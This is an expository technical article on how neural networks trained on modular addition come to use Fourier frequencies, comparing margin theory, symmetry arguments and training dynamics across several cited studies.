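Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that features can improve and held-out accuracy can recover while the loss stays nearly flat, but only from specially constructed initial weights. In experiments with other primes, 9 of 10 one-layer networks met stricter criteria at p = 23, but none did at p = 47, 61 or 101, where the networks still got some training pairs wrong. A one-block transformer at p = 113 passed a similar test in all 10 runs, and its training loss rose by a median of 33% while it learned to generalize. That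 result depended on gradually reducing the scale of the transformer's output. Without the scaling factor, the training loss fell by 7% to 10% over the same period.

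## Why some networks keep all frequencies and others a few

Wide networks with one hidden layer usually keep every frequency, while deeper networks keep only a few. Morwani and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of neurons at each of the 35 frequencies in their networks at p = 71, both with squaring neurons and with ReLU. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that their networks at p = 59 kept only three to five of 29 frequencies. Those networks have two hidden layers and a trained *embedding*, which turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers.

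| Network | p | Hidden neurons | Optimizer and penalty | Share of table used | Frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues, squaring | 71 | 500 | gradient descent, L2,3 | 100% | all 35 |
| Morwani and colleagues, ReLU | 71 | 500 | gradient descent, L2 | 100% | all 35 |
| He and colleagues, ReLU | 23 | 512 | AdamW | 100% | all 11 |
| *Grokking Can Be Steered*, ReLU | 31 | 256 in each of two layers | Adam, L2 | 60% | about 7 of 15 give 95% of the accuracy |
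| Ding and colleagues, trained embedding | 59 | 100 in each of two layers | AdamW, weight decay 0.5 | 80% | 3 to 5 of 29 |
| Nanda and colleagues, transformer | 113 | 512 | AdamW, weight decay | 30% | 5 of 56 |

The networks differ in so many ways at once that the table alone can't identify the cause.

### Random choice also covers every frequency

The margin theorem predicts that every frequency appears, and in the first three rows every frequency does. But this would also happen if each neuron ended up with a random frequency. With 35 frequencies, a particular one is missing from all 500 neurons with probability

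$$\Big(1-\frac1{35}\Big)^{500}\approx 5\times10^{-7},$$

so the expected number of missing frequencies is 35 times this, or about 0.00002. For 512 neurons and 11 frequencies it is smaller still. Full coverage therefore does not favor the margin account over competition inside each neuron.

Competition assigns frequencies to neurons at random, at least in an idealized setting. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves this for neurons that square their input, apply the same weights to both inputs, and are trained on every input pair. Each neuron is equally likely to end up with any available frequency, because the random starting weights favor none. The neurons also develop independently while the scores are small. In the paper's experiment with 1,024 neurons on the 15-element group of pairs added modulo 3 and modulo 5, all seven frequencies had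 nearly equal numbers of neurons. Random assignment would give about 146 neurons per frequency, with a standard deviation of 11.

A narrower network would provide a better test. At p = 71, 210 neurons are enough for the maximum margin, but each frequency needs at least three of them so that the unwanted waves can cancel. If each of the 210 neurons had a random frequency, on average about two of the 35 frequencies would have fewer than three neurons. With 500 neurons, the expected number is only 0.002.

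In wide networks, the neurons' norms are more informative than the number of neurons at each frequency. Random assignment of 500 neurons gives each frequency about 14 ± 4 neurons, but at the maximum L2,3 margin the cubed norms must add up to the same total at every frequency. A frequency with 10 neurons would therefore need norms about 22% larger than a frequency with 18, because (18/10)^{1/3} ≈ 1.22. If all the neurons had the same norm, the totals would vary as much as the counts do, by about 26%.

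This difference also affects the margin. With exactly equal totals, the weighted cosines add up to −0.014 at every wrong answer. Random deviations of 26% would raise the largest of these sums to about 0.05. If the unwanted waves still cancel, a network that stays at its random assignment, with equal neurons, has (1 − 0.05) × 70/71, or about 94%, of the maximum margin. A network that gets closer to the maximum must have adjusted its norms. Morwani and colleagues' histograms show how many neurons each frequency has, but not how large those neurons are.

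He et al. did look at neuron sizes and found nearly identical amplitudes across all 512 neurons. This doesn't settle the question either, because if neurons were assigned at random to 11 frequencies, the number per frequency would vary by only about 14%, and differences in norm of about 5% would compensate. Their neurons are also ReLUs, which the L2,3 theorem doesn't cover.

### Losing frequencies through a shared embedding

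Random assignment does not describe the deeper networks. With 100 first-layer neurons and 29 frequencies, it would leave out about one frequency on average, but Ding and colleagues' networks lost at least 24. With the transformer's 512 neurons and 56 frequencies, it would leave out 0.006 on average, but the transformer lost 51.

One likely reason is that the neurons in these networks share an embedding. With one-hot inputs, each neuron has its own p input weights, so one neuron can lose a frequency while another keeps it. When there is an embedding, all neurons receive their inputs through the same p embedding vectors, so a frequency that disappears from the embedding is missing from every neuron's input. The frequencies therefore compete across the whole network.

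Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each frequency in the embedding during training. A few frequencies stayed strong, and the rest fell almost to zero. Without weight decay, every frequency remained, but the networks didn't generalize. As the researchers increased weight decay, the number of remaining frequencies gradually dropped.

Random initialization helps explain why networks trained without weight decay keep all frequencies. The embedding starts as random numbers with standard deviation 1, so it contains every frequency at roughly similar strength. At the default settings, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 at every step before adding the gradient update. A frequency that the gradient doesn't renew therefore falls to 0.7% of its initial amplitude in 1,000 steps, and training lasts 30,000. Without weight decay, that frequency keeps its initial amplitude whether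 or not the network uses it, so its presence in the embedding doesn't show that the network uses it for addition.

Weight decay can also remove whole neurons, as Wang and colleagues observed. A network with few surviving neurons could easily miss frequencies by chance, since 20 neurons with random frequencies would cover only about 17 of the 56. This can't explain the transformer, which used only five frequencies even though 433 of its neurons each had one clearly dominant frequency.

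Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survive when p is larger and when the embedding has more dimensions. They varied the dimension from 16 to 128 and compared it to the resources of an ecosystem, where more resources can support more species. Random initialization may also help explain the effect of dimension. A frequency's initial strength is a sum of d random contributions, where d is the dimension, so it varies between frequencies by about 1/√d, which is 25% at d = 16 and 9% at d = 128. Frequencies therefore start with more similar strengths in larger embeddings, and more of them may survive until the network has fitted its data.

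The networks can manage with fewer than three frequencies, but they rarely end up there. Ding and colleagues deleted all but one, two or three frequencies from the embedding. The loss stayed high with one, remained considerable with two and came close to zero with three. They also started training from embeddings that contained only chosen frequencies:

- With only the frequency that had been strongest in an earlier run, training revived others, and the network ended with four.
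- With the two that had been strongest, the network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ using just those two.
- With one or two random frequencies, at least three survived.

The squaring networks built from balanced groups of eight neurons never regain a missing frequency when trained on the full table. Ding and colleagues' networks lack that balance, and the gradient can mix frequencies because the weights after the embedding start out random and a fifth of the table is left out of training.

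### Fewer frequencies under the L2 norm

Weight decay penalizes the L2 norm, and under this norm the largest margin may not need every frequency. For squaring neurons we can compare different sets of frequencies directly. Take K frequencies and give each the group of eight neurons from the maximum-margin construction, all with amplitude λ. Each neuron has three lists of weights with squared norm pλ²/2, so the squared L2 norm of the network is

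$$8K\cdot\frac{3p\lambda^2}{2}=12\,pK\lambda^2 .$$

Setting this to 1 gives λ = (12pK)^{−1/2}. The margin is 4λ³(K − M), where M is again the largest sum of the K cosines at a wrong answer, and therefore

$$\text{L2 margin}=\frac{4}{(12p)^{3/2}}\cdot\frac{1-M/K}{\sqrt K}.$$

Under the L2,3 norm, only the factor 1 − M/K depends on the choice of frequencies. The L2 norm adds a division by √K because it favors a few large neurons over many small ones, and with fewer frequencies each frequency's group can be larger.

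At p = 7 the last fraction is 0.38 for one frequency, 0.57 for the best pair and 0.67 for all three, so the full set still has the largest margin. At p = 113, all 56 frequencies give

$$\frac{1+0.5/56}{\sqrt{56}}=0.135,$$

while the transformer's five frequencies, for which M = 2.59, give

$$\frac{1-2.59/5}{\sqrt5}=0.216 .$$

The five frequencies have 1.6 times the L2 margin of the full set but less than half its L2,3 margin. No set of 22 or more frequencies with equal amplitudes can match their L2 margin. The smallest lead over a wrong answer, 1 − M/K, cannot exceed the average lead, which is 113/112. Dividing 113/112 by √22 gives less than the five frequencies' value of 0.216, and dividing by √K for a larger set gives even less.

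The L2 norm also changes the comparison with memorizing. The memorizing network spreads its weights over 2p² neurons, or 25,538 at p = 113, so its margin under L2 is less than 2% of that of the network with 56 frequencies. A network with only frequencies 1 and 15 has about 26 times the memorizing network's margin. Under the L2,3 norm, the memorizing network had 13% of the 56-frequency network's margin, which was more than the network with frequencies 1 and 15 had.

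The same reasoning extends roughly to networks of other degrees. Suppose that each frequency has its own part of the network, and that multiplying the part's weights by c multiplies its output by c^ν. If K parts share a total L2 norm of 1 equally, each has norm 1/√K and an output proportional to K^{−ν/2}. The margin is then proportional to

$$K^{1-\nu/2}\Big(1-\frac MK\Big).$$

The next table gives the result for several sets, with the margin of the full set as the unit.

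| Frequencies at p = 113 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one | 0.0015 | 0.011 | 0.086 |
| 1, 15 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 40, 44, 53 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 3.4 |
| 2, 9, 19, 31 | 0.34 | 1.27 | 4.7 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 5.4 |
| the 28 that are squares modulo 113, up to sign | 0.91 | 1.28 | 1.8 |
| all 56 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The full set of frequencies has the largest margin at degree 2, but at higher degrees the L2 norm favors small sets of more than one frequency. This may explain why deeper networks trained with weight decay keep only a few frequencies, but it has not been proven. The table compares only a handful of constructed networks, nobody has determined the best weights under the L2 norm, and the frequencies in a real deep network share weights instead of having separate parts.

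### How well this fits the observations

Most of the networks fit the pattern. A ReLU network with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer has degree 2, and Morwani and colleagues' network of this kind kept all 35 frequencies under an L2 penalty. The ReLU network of He and colleagues kept all 11 at p = 23. For the same p, a network with squaring neurons and an L2 penalty would have had an 18% larger margin using only frequencies 1, 5 and 8 than using all 11. Morwani and colleagues' squaring network has degree 3, but its L2,3 penalty removes the advantage of small sets of frequencies.

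In Ding and colleagues' networks, a signal passes through four layers of weights, and few frequencies remain. The transformer isn't homogeneous, but its signal also passes through several layers. The argument is also consistent with the number of frequencies growing with p. Adding frequencies raises 1 − M/K substantially until K is of the order of log p. After that, the disadvantage of extra parts outweighs the small gains, so the favored number should grow slowly with p. The argument doesn't explain why more frequencies remain in larger embeddings.

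Nanda and colleagues' transformers kept more frequencies with dropout than with weight decay, as expected if the L2 penalty favors small sets. But even with dropout they kept at most nine of 56, so weight decay can't be the only cause of sparsity.

The networks trained to add three, four and five numbers are harder to explain. They have one hidden layer and degrees of 4 to 6, yet their neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. If those runs used ordinary weight decay, which is unclear, a high degree and an L2 penalty aren't enough to produce a small set of frequencies. The networks were also trained on half of the possible inputs, so missing data doesn't always produce a small set either.

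In an ablation study, He and colleagues built predictors from 128 neurons of fixed size at p = 23 and varied the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. They conclude that using every frequency is the most efficient arrangement, which is true when the number and size of the neurons are fixed. But a network under L2 weight decay can also shrink some neurons to zero and enlarge others. The ablation therefore doesn't contradict the advantage of small frequency sets at degree 3, which comes from this resizing.

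Competition between frequencies would produce a similar pattern, because larger groups grow faster in percentage terms at degree 3 but not at degree 2. The number of frequencies therefore doesn't tell us whether a deep network keeps only a few because small sets have larger L2 margins or because those few outgrew the rest early in training. It would help to train the same squaring network at p = 113 under an L2 and an L2,3 penalty, from the same random starts, and count the frequencies. Starting some of the L2 runs with all 56 frequencies equally strong would then show whether a small set still emerges.

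### The learning rule

The *learning rule*, meaning how training computes the gradient signal and turns it into weight changes, also affects how a network spreads out its computation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) examines this in networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons at p = 31. It measures the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer by

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

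where a_j is the norm of the weights leading out of neuron j. If 154 neurons have equal norms and the rest have none, the result is 154.

Ordinary training with Adam gave an effective number of about 154, and about 84 of the 256 neurons had almost no outgoing weight. The researchers then changed one step by rescaling the gradient of each first-layer neuron's incoming weights to the layer's average gradient length before Adam used it, without changing its direction. This *credit equalization* raised the effective number to 254.

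| | Ordinary training | Credit equalization |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons | 154 | 254 |
| Average lead of the correct answer | 5.02 | 5.15 |
| L2 norm of all weights | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The average lead is taken over the training pairs, so it differs from the worst-case margin in the theorems. Ignoring its biases, the network is homogeneous of degree 3 in its weights, so we can compare the average leads after dividing each by the cube of its network's norm. The equalized network's normalized lead is only about 4% lower. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same normalized average lead even when one spreads its computation over 100 more neurons.

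The difference comes from the balance between the gradient and weight decay. In this version of Adam, weight decay enters the gradient before Adam rescales it. If a neuron's own gradient is small, the decay term dominates its update and the neuron shrinks. When the researchers left the gradients alone and rescaled only the decay term for each neuron, the effective number of frequencies was again about 254. When they equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay, the number stayed near 147. These controls are good evidence that the ratio causes the difference.

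The concentration also develops late. When the networks first fitted their training data, nearly all 256 neurons had similar outgoing norms. The effective number of neurons had fallen to between 151 and 172 by the time test accuracy reached 95%. Turning on credit equalization at that point raised the number above 243 within 300 passes through the data. So early competition alone can't determine how many neurons a network uses.

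The number of frequencies also depends on the learning rule. A network trained the ordinary way needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of its accuracy, while one trained with *deep feedback control* needed 9.3. In deep feedback control, a controller pushes the network's output toward the right answer, and each layer learns from the resulting corrections. The average lead was 5.02 for ordinary training and only 0.54 for deep feedback control, mostly because the second network's weights have half the norm. After dividing by the cube of the norm, the lead is about 15% lower for deep feedback control.

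Credit equalization allows a closer comparison. This table shows test accuracy with only the strongest input frequencies left in place:

| Frequencies kept, out of 15 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit equalization | 42% | 69% | 86% | 93% | 96% |

The equalized network needs about ten frequencies to recover 95% of its accuracy, compared with seven or eight for the ordinary one. But equalization made individual neurons more selective. On average, the strongest frequency held 88% of the squared strength of a neuron's input weights, up from 67%.

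Networks with very different numbers of frequencies can have similar margins. In the degree-3 column for p = 113, a set of four frequencies has 1.27 times the L2 margin of the full set, and a set of 28 has 1.28 times. When margins are this close, details such as how the optimizer applies weight decay can determine how many frequencies remain.

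## Whether theory predicts which frequencies a network picks

If we know a neuron's initial weights, we can use theory to predict fairly well which frequency will dominate in that neuron. Nobody can yet predict the whole set of frequencies that a sparse network keeps. For prime p, every frequency gives the same margin, so we can't use the margin to predict which ones the network will keep.

### Every frequency has the same margin

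Take any network and any number t from 1 to p − 1, and build a second network with the weights

$$u'(a)=u(ta),\qquad v'(b)=v(tb),\qquad w'(c)=w(tc),$$

where the products are modulo p. The second network's score for c on the pair (a, b) is the first network's score for tc on the pair (ta, tb). Since ta + tb = t(a + b), right answers correspond to right answers. And since p is prime, multiplying by t only reorders the numbers. The two networks therefore have the same leads in a different order, so their margins are equal. Their weights are also the same numbers in a different order, so the L2 and L2,3 norms agree as well.

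The frequencies do change. A cosine of frequency k becomes one of frequency tk, and for any two nonzero frequencies, some t takes the first to the second. With p = 7 and t = 2, frequency 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4 (the same as 3), and 3 becomes 6 (the same as 1).

The same argument applies to training. If the initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, a reordered set of weights is as likely as the original. Gradient descent and Adam treat all positions alike, so training from the reordered weights gives the same result, reordered. Choosing the held-out pairs at random doesn't favor any ordering either. Over many runs, every frequency must therefore survive equally often, whatever the depth of the network. Ding and colleagues' networks kept three to five of 29 frequencies, so each frequency should survive in about 10% to 17% of runs. If frequency 1 survived more often than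 frequency 20, we should first suspect that the initial weights were not drawn evenly.

### Some sets have larger margins than others

Relabeling can't turn every set of frequencies into every other set. The margin depends on M, the largest sum of the cosines at a wrong answer, and M can differ between sets that no relabeling connects.

At p = 7 there are three pairs of frequencies, and multiplying by 2 takes {1, 2} to {2, 3} and then to {1, 3}. All pairs are equivalent. At p = 11 there are ten pairs, which form two classes:

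| Pairs at p = 11 | M | Fraction of the largest L2,3 margin, equal shares | Fraction with the best shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {2, 4}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}, {1, 5} | 1.26 | 34% | 46% |
| {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 5}, {4, 5} | 0.70 | 59% | 68% |

In the first class, one frequency is twice the other, up to sign. For {1, 2}, an answer that is off by 1 gets 0.84 from one frequency and 0.42 from the other, so both raise the wrong answer's score. For {1, 3}, the same answer gets 0.84 and −0.14. The two classes rank the same way under the L2 norm if both frequencies have equal amplitude, because only the number of frequencies and M matter.

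If training always found the largest margin for two frequencies, it would pick a pair from the second class, but all five pairs in that class have the same margin. At p = 113, the 3,819,816 ways to choose five of the 56 frequencies form 68,211 classes of 56 sets each. Even if we knew the right class, the margin would give us only a 1-in-56 chance of guessing the right set.

We can still ask whether trained networks keep sets with unusually large margins. For a rough estimate, treat the cosines of a random set as cosines of independent random angles at each wrong answer. A sum of five such cosines exceeds 2.59 about 5% of the time. At p = 113 there are 56 wrong answers up to sign, so the chance that none of them exceeds 2.59 is about 0.95⁵⁶, or roughly 5%. The same calculation for three of the transformers trained by Nanda and colleagues gives:

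| Frequencies kept | M | Random sets with M at least as low |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 44, 53 | 2.45 | about 30% |
| 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.63 | about 18% |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.59 | about 5% |

All three sets do better than most random ones. This weakly supports the idea that training tends to select complementary frequencies, but three networks are too few to rule out chance. The estimate also ignores the dependence between wrong answers and the unequal strengths of the frequencies.

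### What breaks the symmetry

The symmetry holds for averages over many runs. In any single run, the initial weights contain more of some frequencies than others. The choice of held-out pairs also favors some frequencies, and early in training its effect can be larger than that of the full table.

A composite p breaks the symmetry between frequencies permanently. When p = 15, multiplying by t is a relabeling only if t shares no factor with 15. Frequencies 1, 2, 4 and 7 are therefore interchangeable, and so are 3 and 6, but 5 is not interchangeable with any other. Frequency 5 repeats every three steps, so it determines only the remainder modulo 3, while frequencies 3 and 6 determine only the remainder modulo 5. A network with only frequencies 3 and 6 gives an answer that is off by 5 the same score as the right one, so its margin is not positive. A network with frequencies 3 and 5 can get every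 sum right, because the two remainders together determine the sum modulo 15.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that each neuron is equally likely to end up with any frequency. The theorem concerns the early stage of training and holds for every odd p, including composites such as 15, where one might expect neurons to prefer some frequencies. It also shows that a neuron's phase is uniformly distributed and independent of its frequency.

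The equations for early training have more symmetry than the addition table. While the scores are small, every frequency grows independently by the same equation, so swapping any two frequencies doesn't change the dynamics. Once the scores become large, the frequencies affect one another, and the only remaining symmetries are the relabelings.

Finally, the input encoding can favor a frequency. One-hot lists contain all frequencies equally, but other encodings need not.

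### Predicting the winner in one neuron

According to He and colleagues' rule, the winning frequency tends to have a large initial amplitude and a small phase misalignment. When one frequency has the larger amplitude and another has the smaller misalignment, Wang and colleagues compare their *blow-up times*. A frequency's blow-up time is the finite time it takes to grow to infinite size in the simplified equations, and the frequency with the shortest one becomes dominant.

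We can work this time out for a neuron with separate weights u, v and w. Suppose a frequency has the same amplitude x in all three lists and misalignment D. In suitable units of time s,

$$\frac{dx}{ds}=x^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{ds}=-3x\sin D .$$

These equations keep x³ sin D constant. If D starts at D₀, at most 90 degrees, and x starts at x₀, then cos D equals √(1 − (x₀/x)⁶ sin² D₀) at all later times. Substituting z = x₀/x gives the blow-up time

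$$s^*=\frac{T(D_0)}{x_0},\qquad T(D_0)=\int_0^1\frac{dz}{\sqrt{1-z^6\sin^2D_0}} .$$

Beyond 90 degrees the amplitude first shrinks and then grows, and adding the two parts gives the last two columns here:

| Initial misalignment | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 2.04 |

The frequency with the largest initial amplitude does not always win, and neither does the best-aligned one. Suppose frequency A starts with amplitude 1 and a misalignment of 90 degrees, which gives it a blow-up time of 1.21. An aligned frequency with amplitude 0.9 blows up at time 1/0.9 = 1.11, before A, so it wins although it starts smaller. If its amplitude is 0.8 instead, it blows up at 1.25 and loses to A.

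Weight decay doesn't change the order in which frequencies blow up in these equations. Wang and colleagues show that it lengthens the blow-up times by applying the same increasing function to each. It can also stop a slow frequency from blowing up at all.

If all phases start aligned and each frequency has the same amplitude in the input and output weights, the prediction is simpler. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that the frequency with the largest initial amplitude then wins, and gives a sufficient training time. Apart from constants, the part that depends on the winner's lead is

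$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{R-1}{r-1},$$

where α is the winner's initial amplitude, r is its initial amplitude divided by the runner-up's, and R is the ratio we want to reach. For R = 10, the logarithm is 4.5 if the winner starts 10% ahead and 6.8 if it starts 1% ahead. Cutting the lead to a tenth therefore makes the wait only about 50% longer. In a real network, though, the scores may become large before the wait is over.

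The rule determines the winning frequency from a given set of weights. This is consistent with the theorem that every frequency is equally likely, because random weights favor each frequency equally often. We have to look at the weights to predict the winner.

### How well the prediction works

Wang and colleagues compared the simplified equations with real training. They trained 50 neurons on the full table for p = 7, using the GELU activation, a smooth function similar to ReLU. They also ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights, with the same weight decay of 0.0001. Every 25 epochs they recorded each neuron's dominant frequency in both systems.

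About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency. Among these, the simplified equations gave the same final frequency as real training 93% of the time, much better than the one-third expected from guessing among three frequencies. The other neurons had no settled frequency to predict, so the success rate is undefined for them.

The test at p = 7 is an easy case because there are only three frequencies. In one list of Gaussian weights, the squared strengths of the frequencies follow an exponential distribution. If their mean is 1, the largest of n squared strengths averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and it exceeds the second largest by 1 on average. That lead is about 55% of the largest value's average with three frequencies (1/1.83), but only about 22% with the 56 frequencies at p = 113 (1/4.61). Which frequency a real neuron picks depends on three lists and their phases, but near ties should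 still be more common when there are more frequencies, so the result at p = 7 doesn't establish the accuracy at p = 113.

The forecast also comes from a second simulation rather than directly from the initial weights. It supports the view that the leading terms of the gradient determine which frequency wins, as the competition account requires. The same comparison would be useful for a rule as simple as the blow-up time.

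### When the inputs favor a frequency

Kunin and colleagues deliberately gave the frequencies unequal strengths. Instead of using one-hot lists, they represented each number a by a template x, a list of p numbers, shifted a places. The network had to produce the template shifted a + b places. For p = 20, their template contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with Fourier coefficients of size 10, 5 and 2.5.

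Recall that the utility of a dormant neuron measures how well its output matches what the network still has to learn. For a neuron of norm 1 at frequency k, the largest possible utility is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{27p^3}}\;|\hat x(k)|^3 .$$

Halving the strength of a frequency therefore cuts its best utility to an eighth. The utilities for frequencies 1, 3 and 5 are in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1, so neurons at frequency 1 should become active first. Each frequency also reduces the loss by a predictable amount, |x̂(k)|²/p:

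| | Before learning | After frequency 1 | After frequency 3 | After frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 6.56 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0 |

Kunin and colleagues trained a network of 18 squaring neurons, which learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. A simulation of the theory closely matched the training curve. The neurons ended up in groups, and those within a group shared a frequency but had different phases.

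Their theorem also states that the utility has no other local maxima than the strongest frequency, which would mean that almost every dormant neuron turns toward it. This part seems to be wrong. Consider a neuron at frequency 3 and call its utility 1, so that frequency 1 offers 8. If we move a share s of the neuron's squared norm to frequency 1, the utility becomes

$$(1-s)^{3/2}+8s^{3/2}.$$

For s = 0.01 this is 0.993, so a small step toward the stronger frequency lowers the value, and frequency 3 is a local maximum too. A neuron whose initial weights strongly favor frequency 3 can settle there, but the growth equations imply that it would need to start about eight times as strong in that frequency as in frequency 1, if both are aligned. Most random neurons don't start that way, so the strongest frequency should still come first, as it did in the experiment.

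With one-hot inputs, all the coefficients have the same size, so this theory doesn't predict which frequencies the network picks. The choice depends on the random initialization.

### Predicting survival in a shared embedding

Ding and colleagues tried to predict which frequencies survive in their networks with a trained embedding. They defined a frequency's *signal* as its squared strength in the embedding. They generated ten random embeddings at p = 59 and trained 50 networks from each, giving every network new random weights in the other layers and a new choice of training pairs. A frequency's *survival rate* is the share of these 50 runs whose final embedding still contained it.

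The correlation between initial signal and survival rate was 0.85, which is high given how similar the signals are at the start. With 128-dimensional embeddings, they vary by about 9%, and the strongest of 29 frequencies typically starts only about 18% above the average.

To test whether the signal causes survival, they changed the strength of only one frequency in the initial embedding. It survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. They also built embeddings in which two random frequencies were strong and the rest had a signal of 10⁻⁶. The stronger of the two always survived, and the second survived more often the closer it was to the first in strength. Sometimes training revived one of the nearly absent frequencies instead, which no rule based on initial strength would predict.

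The correlation of 0.85 is with survival rates, so it overstates how well we can predict a single run. If a frequency survives in half of the runs from one embedding, we can't predict from the embedding alone whether it will survive the next run. If four of 29 frequencies survive on average, the outcome for a frequency in a single run, counted as 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of √(0.138 × 0.862), or 0.345. If survival rates also vary between frequencies with a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation between initial signal and that outcome would be 0.85 × 0.15/0.345, or about 0.37.

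Ding and colleagues added a second predictor, the change in a frequency's signal during the first four steps of training. Weight decay made all the signals shrink at first, but frequencies whose signals shrank less were more likely to survive. Unlike the initial embedding, this measure reflects the other layers and the training pairs. A linear classifier using both the initial signal and the early change separated the frequencies that survived from those that didn't with 83.8% accuracy.

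The classifier's 83.8% accuracy shows real skill if the test set had similar numbers of surviving and dying frequencies, but not if it included all 29 frequencies from each run. If four of the 29 survive, predicting that every frequency dies is right 86% of the time. The perturbation experiment is much better evidence that initialization influences which frequencies survive.

### From one neuron to the whole set

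In a wide network with one-hot inputs, we can predict which frequency each neuron will learn, but this tells us nothing about which frequencies the network learns overall, because it usually learns all of them. The overall set matters more in a sparse network, which learns only a few frequencies. There we can't consider each frequency separately, because what one neuron has already learned changes what the others can usefully learn.

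In Kunin and colleagues' account, once the active neurons have learned a frequency, its term drops out of the dormant neurons' utility and the terms for all other frequencies stay the same. They prove this for modular addition under a squared-error loss, where six aligned neurons are enough to learn a frequency, on the simplifying assumption that the six become active together. A dormant neuron that was turning toward frequency 1 may therefore have to turn toward another if the active neurons learn frequency 1 first, so its initial weights don't determine its final frequency.

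Which frequency the network learns next depends on the loss function. Suppose a network with p = 11 and one-hot inputs has learned only frequency 1. Under squared error, the four missing frequencies have equal utility, so each is equally likely to be learned second. The final pair would then belong to each of the two classes with probability 1/2.

Under cross-entropy, the network mostly confuses the right answer with answers that are off by 1, once frequency 1 is strong. By the growth equation for balanced groups of squaring neurons, the push on a missing frequency k is then proportional to 1 − cos(2πk/11):

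| Frequency | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.58 | 1.14 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| Margin of its pair with frequency 1 (equal shares) | 34% | 59% | 59% | 34% |

Frequency 5 gets the strongest push because it best separates the answers that the network confuses at that moment. But the pair {1, 5} belongs to the class with the smaller margin. Learning whichever frequency helps most at each step can therefore produce a different set than maximizing the margin would. The network can still pick frequency 4 over frequency 5 if the random start makes frequency 4 about 18% stronger.

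This suggests training many networks at p = 11 that keep only two frequencies and counting how often the pair comes from each class. Margin maximization favors the second class, while independent random choice favors neither.

Ding and colleagues studied how frequencies interact by fitting equations to their signals during training. They first tried predator-prey equations from ecology, which contain products of two signals. These fitted almost perfectly but had so many free coefficients that errors built up when the researchers used them to compute a whole run. A linear system, in which each signal's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the signals, worked better. It still fitted well when they forced most of the weights to zero, and some pairs of frequencies appeared to help each other and others to compete.

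Such a fit describes a run after the fact, so it can't predict which frequencies will survive. The relabeling symmetry implies that, averaged over random starts, the effect of frequency 1 on frequency 2 must equal the effect of 2 on 4, and of t on 2t for every t. At p = 59, this reduces the 812 possible effects between different frequencies to 28 averages. If those averages were stable across runs, they would show which frequencies work well together.

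### Selection as an open problem

*Math for AI safety*, Lionel Levine's September 2026 survey for mathematicians, poses an open problem about which representations a network learns. For a fixed finite group, a network with one hidden layer is trained from Gaussian weights by gradient flow on cross-entropy with weight decay. The irreducible representations that appear in the trained network's outputs form a random set. The problem is to find the probability of each set as a function of the network's width and the strength of weight decay.

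For addition modulo a prime, the symmetry argument shows only that every frequency is equally likely to appear, and that any two sets of frequencies in the same class are equally likely. We still don't know how likely a network is to pick a given number of frequencies, or how the probability divides among the classes.

Groups such as the permutations of five objects are harder, because no relabeling can turn a representation of dimension 1 into one of dimension 4, so even single representations can have different probabilities of being learned. Levine says a theorem would have to explain the tables of learned representations from Chughtai and colleagues. Random weights tend to contain more of the larger representations, but this can't explain the tables by itself, since those networks never learned the largest one.

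The *local learning coefficient* measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights around a solution shrinks as we demand a better fit. A smaller coefficient means nearly optimal weights are more plentiful. In another problem in the survey, Levine asks whether, among exact solutions of modular addition near a Fourier solution, those with the smallest coefficient must have single-frequency neurons. If so, that would be a third reason for single frequencies, besides margin and competition. But it couldn't explain why a network picks frequency 14 over 15 at p = 113, because relabeling changes neither the loss nor the volume of a region of weights, so both have the same coefficient.

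Levine's interest in selection comes from AI safety. Training can select different algorithms that fit the same data equally well but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The choice matters less in modular addition, because any set of frequencies with a positive margin over the full table gives the correct answers.
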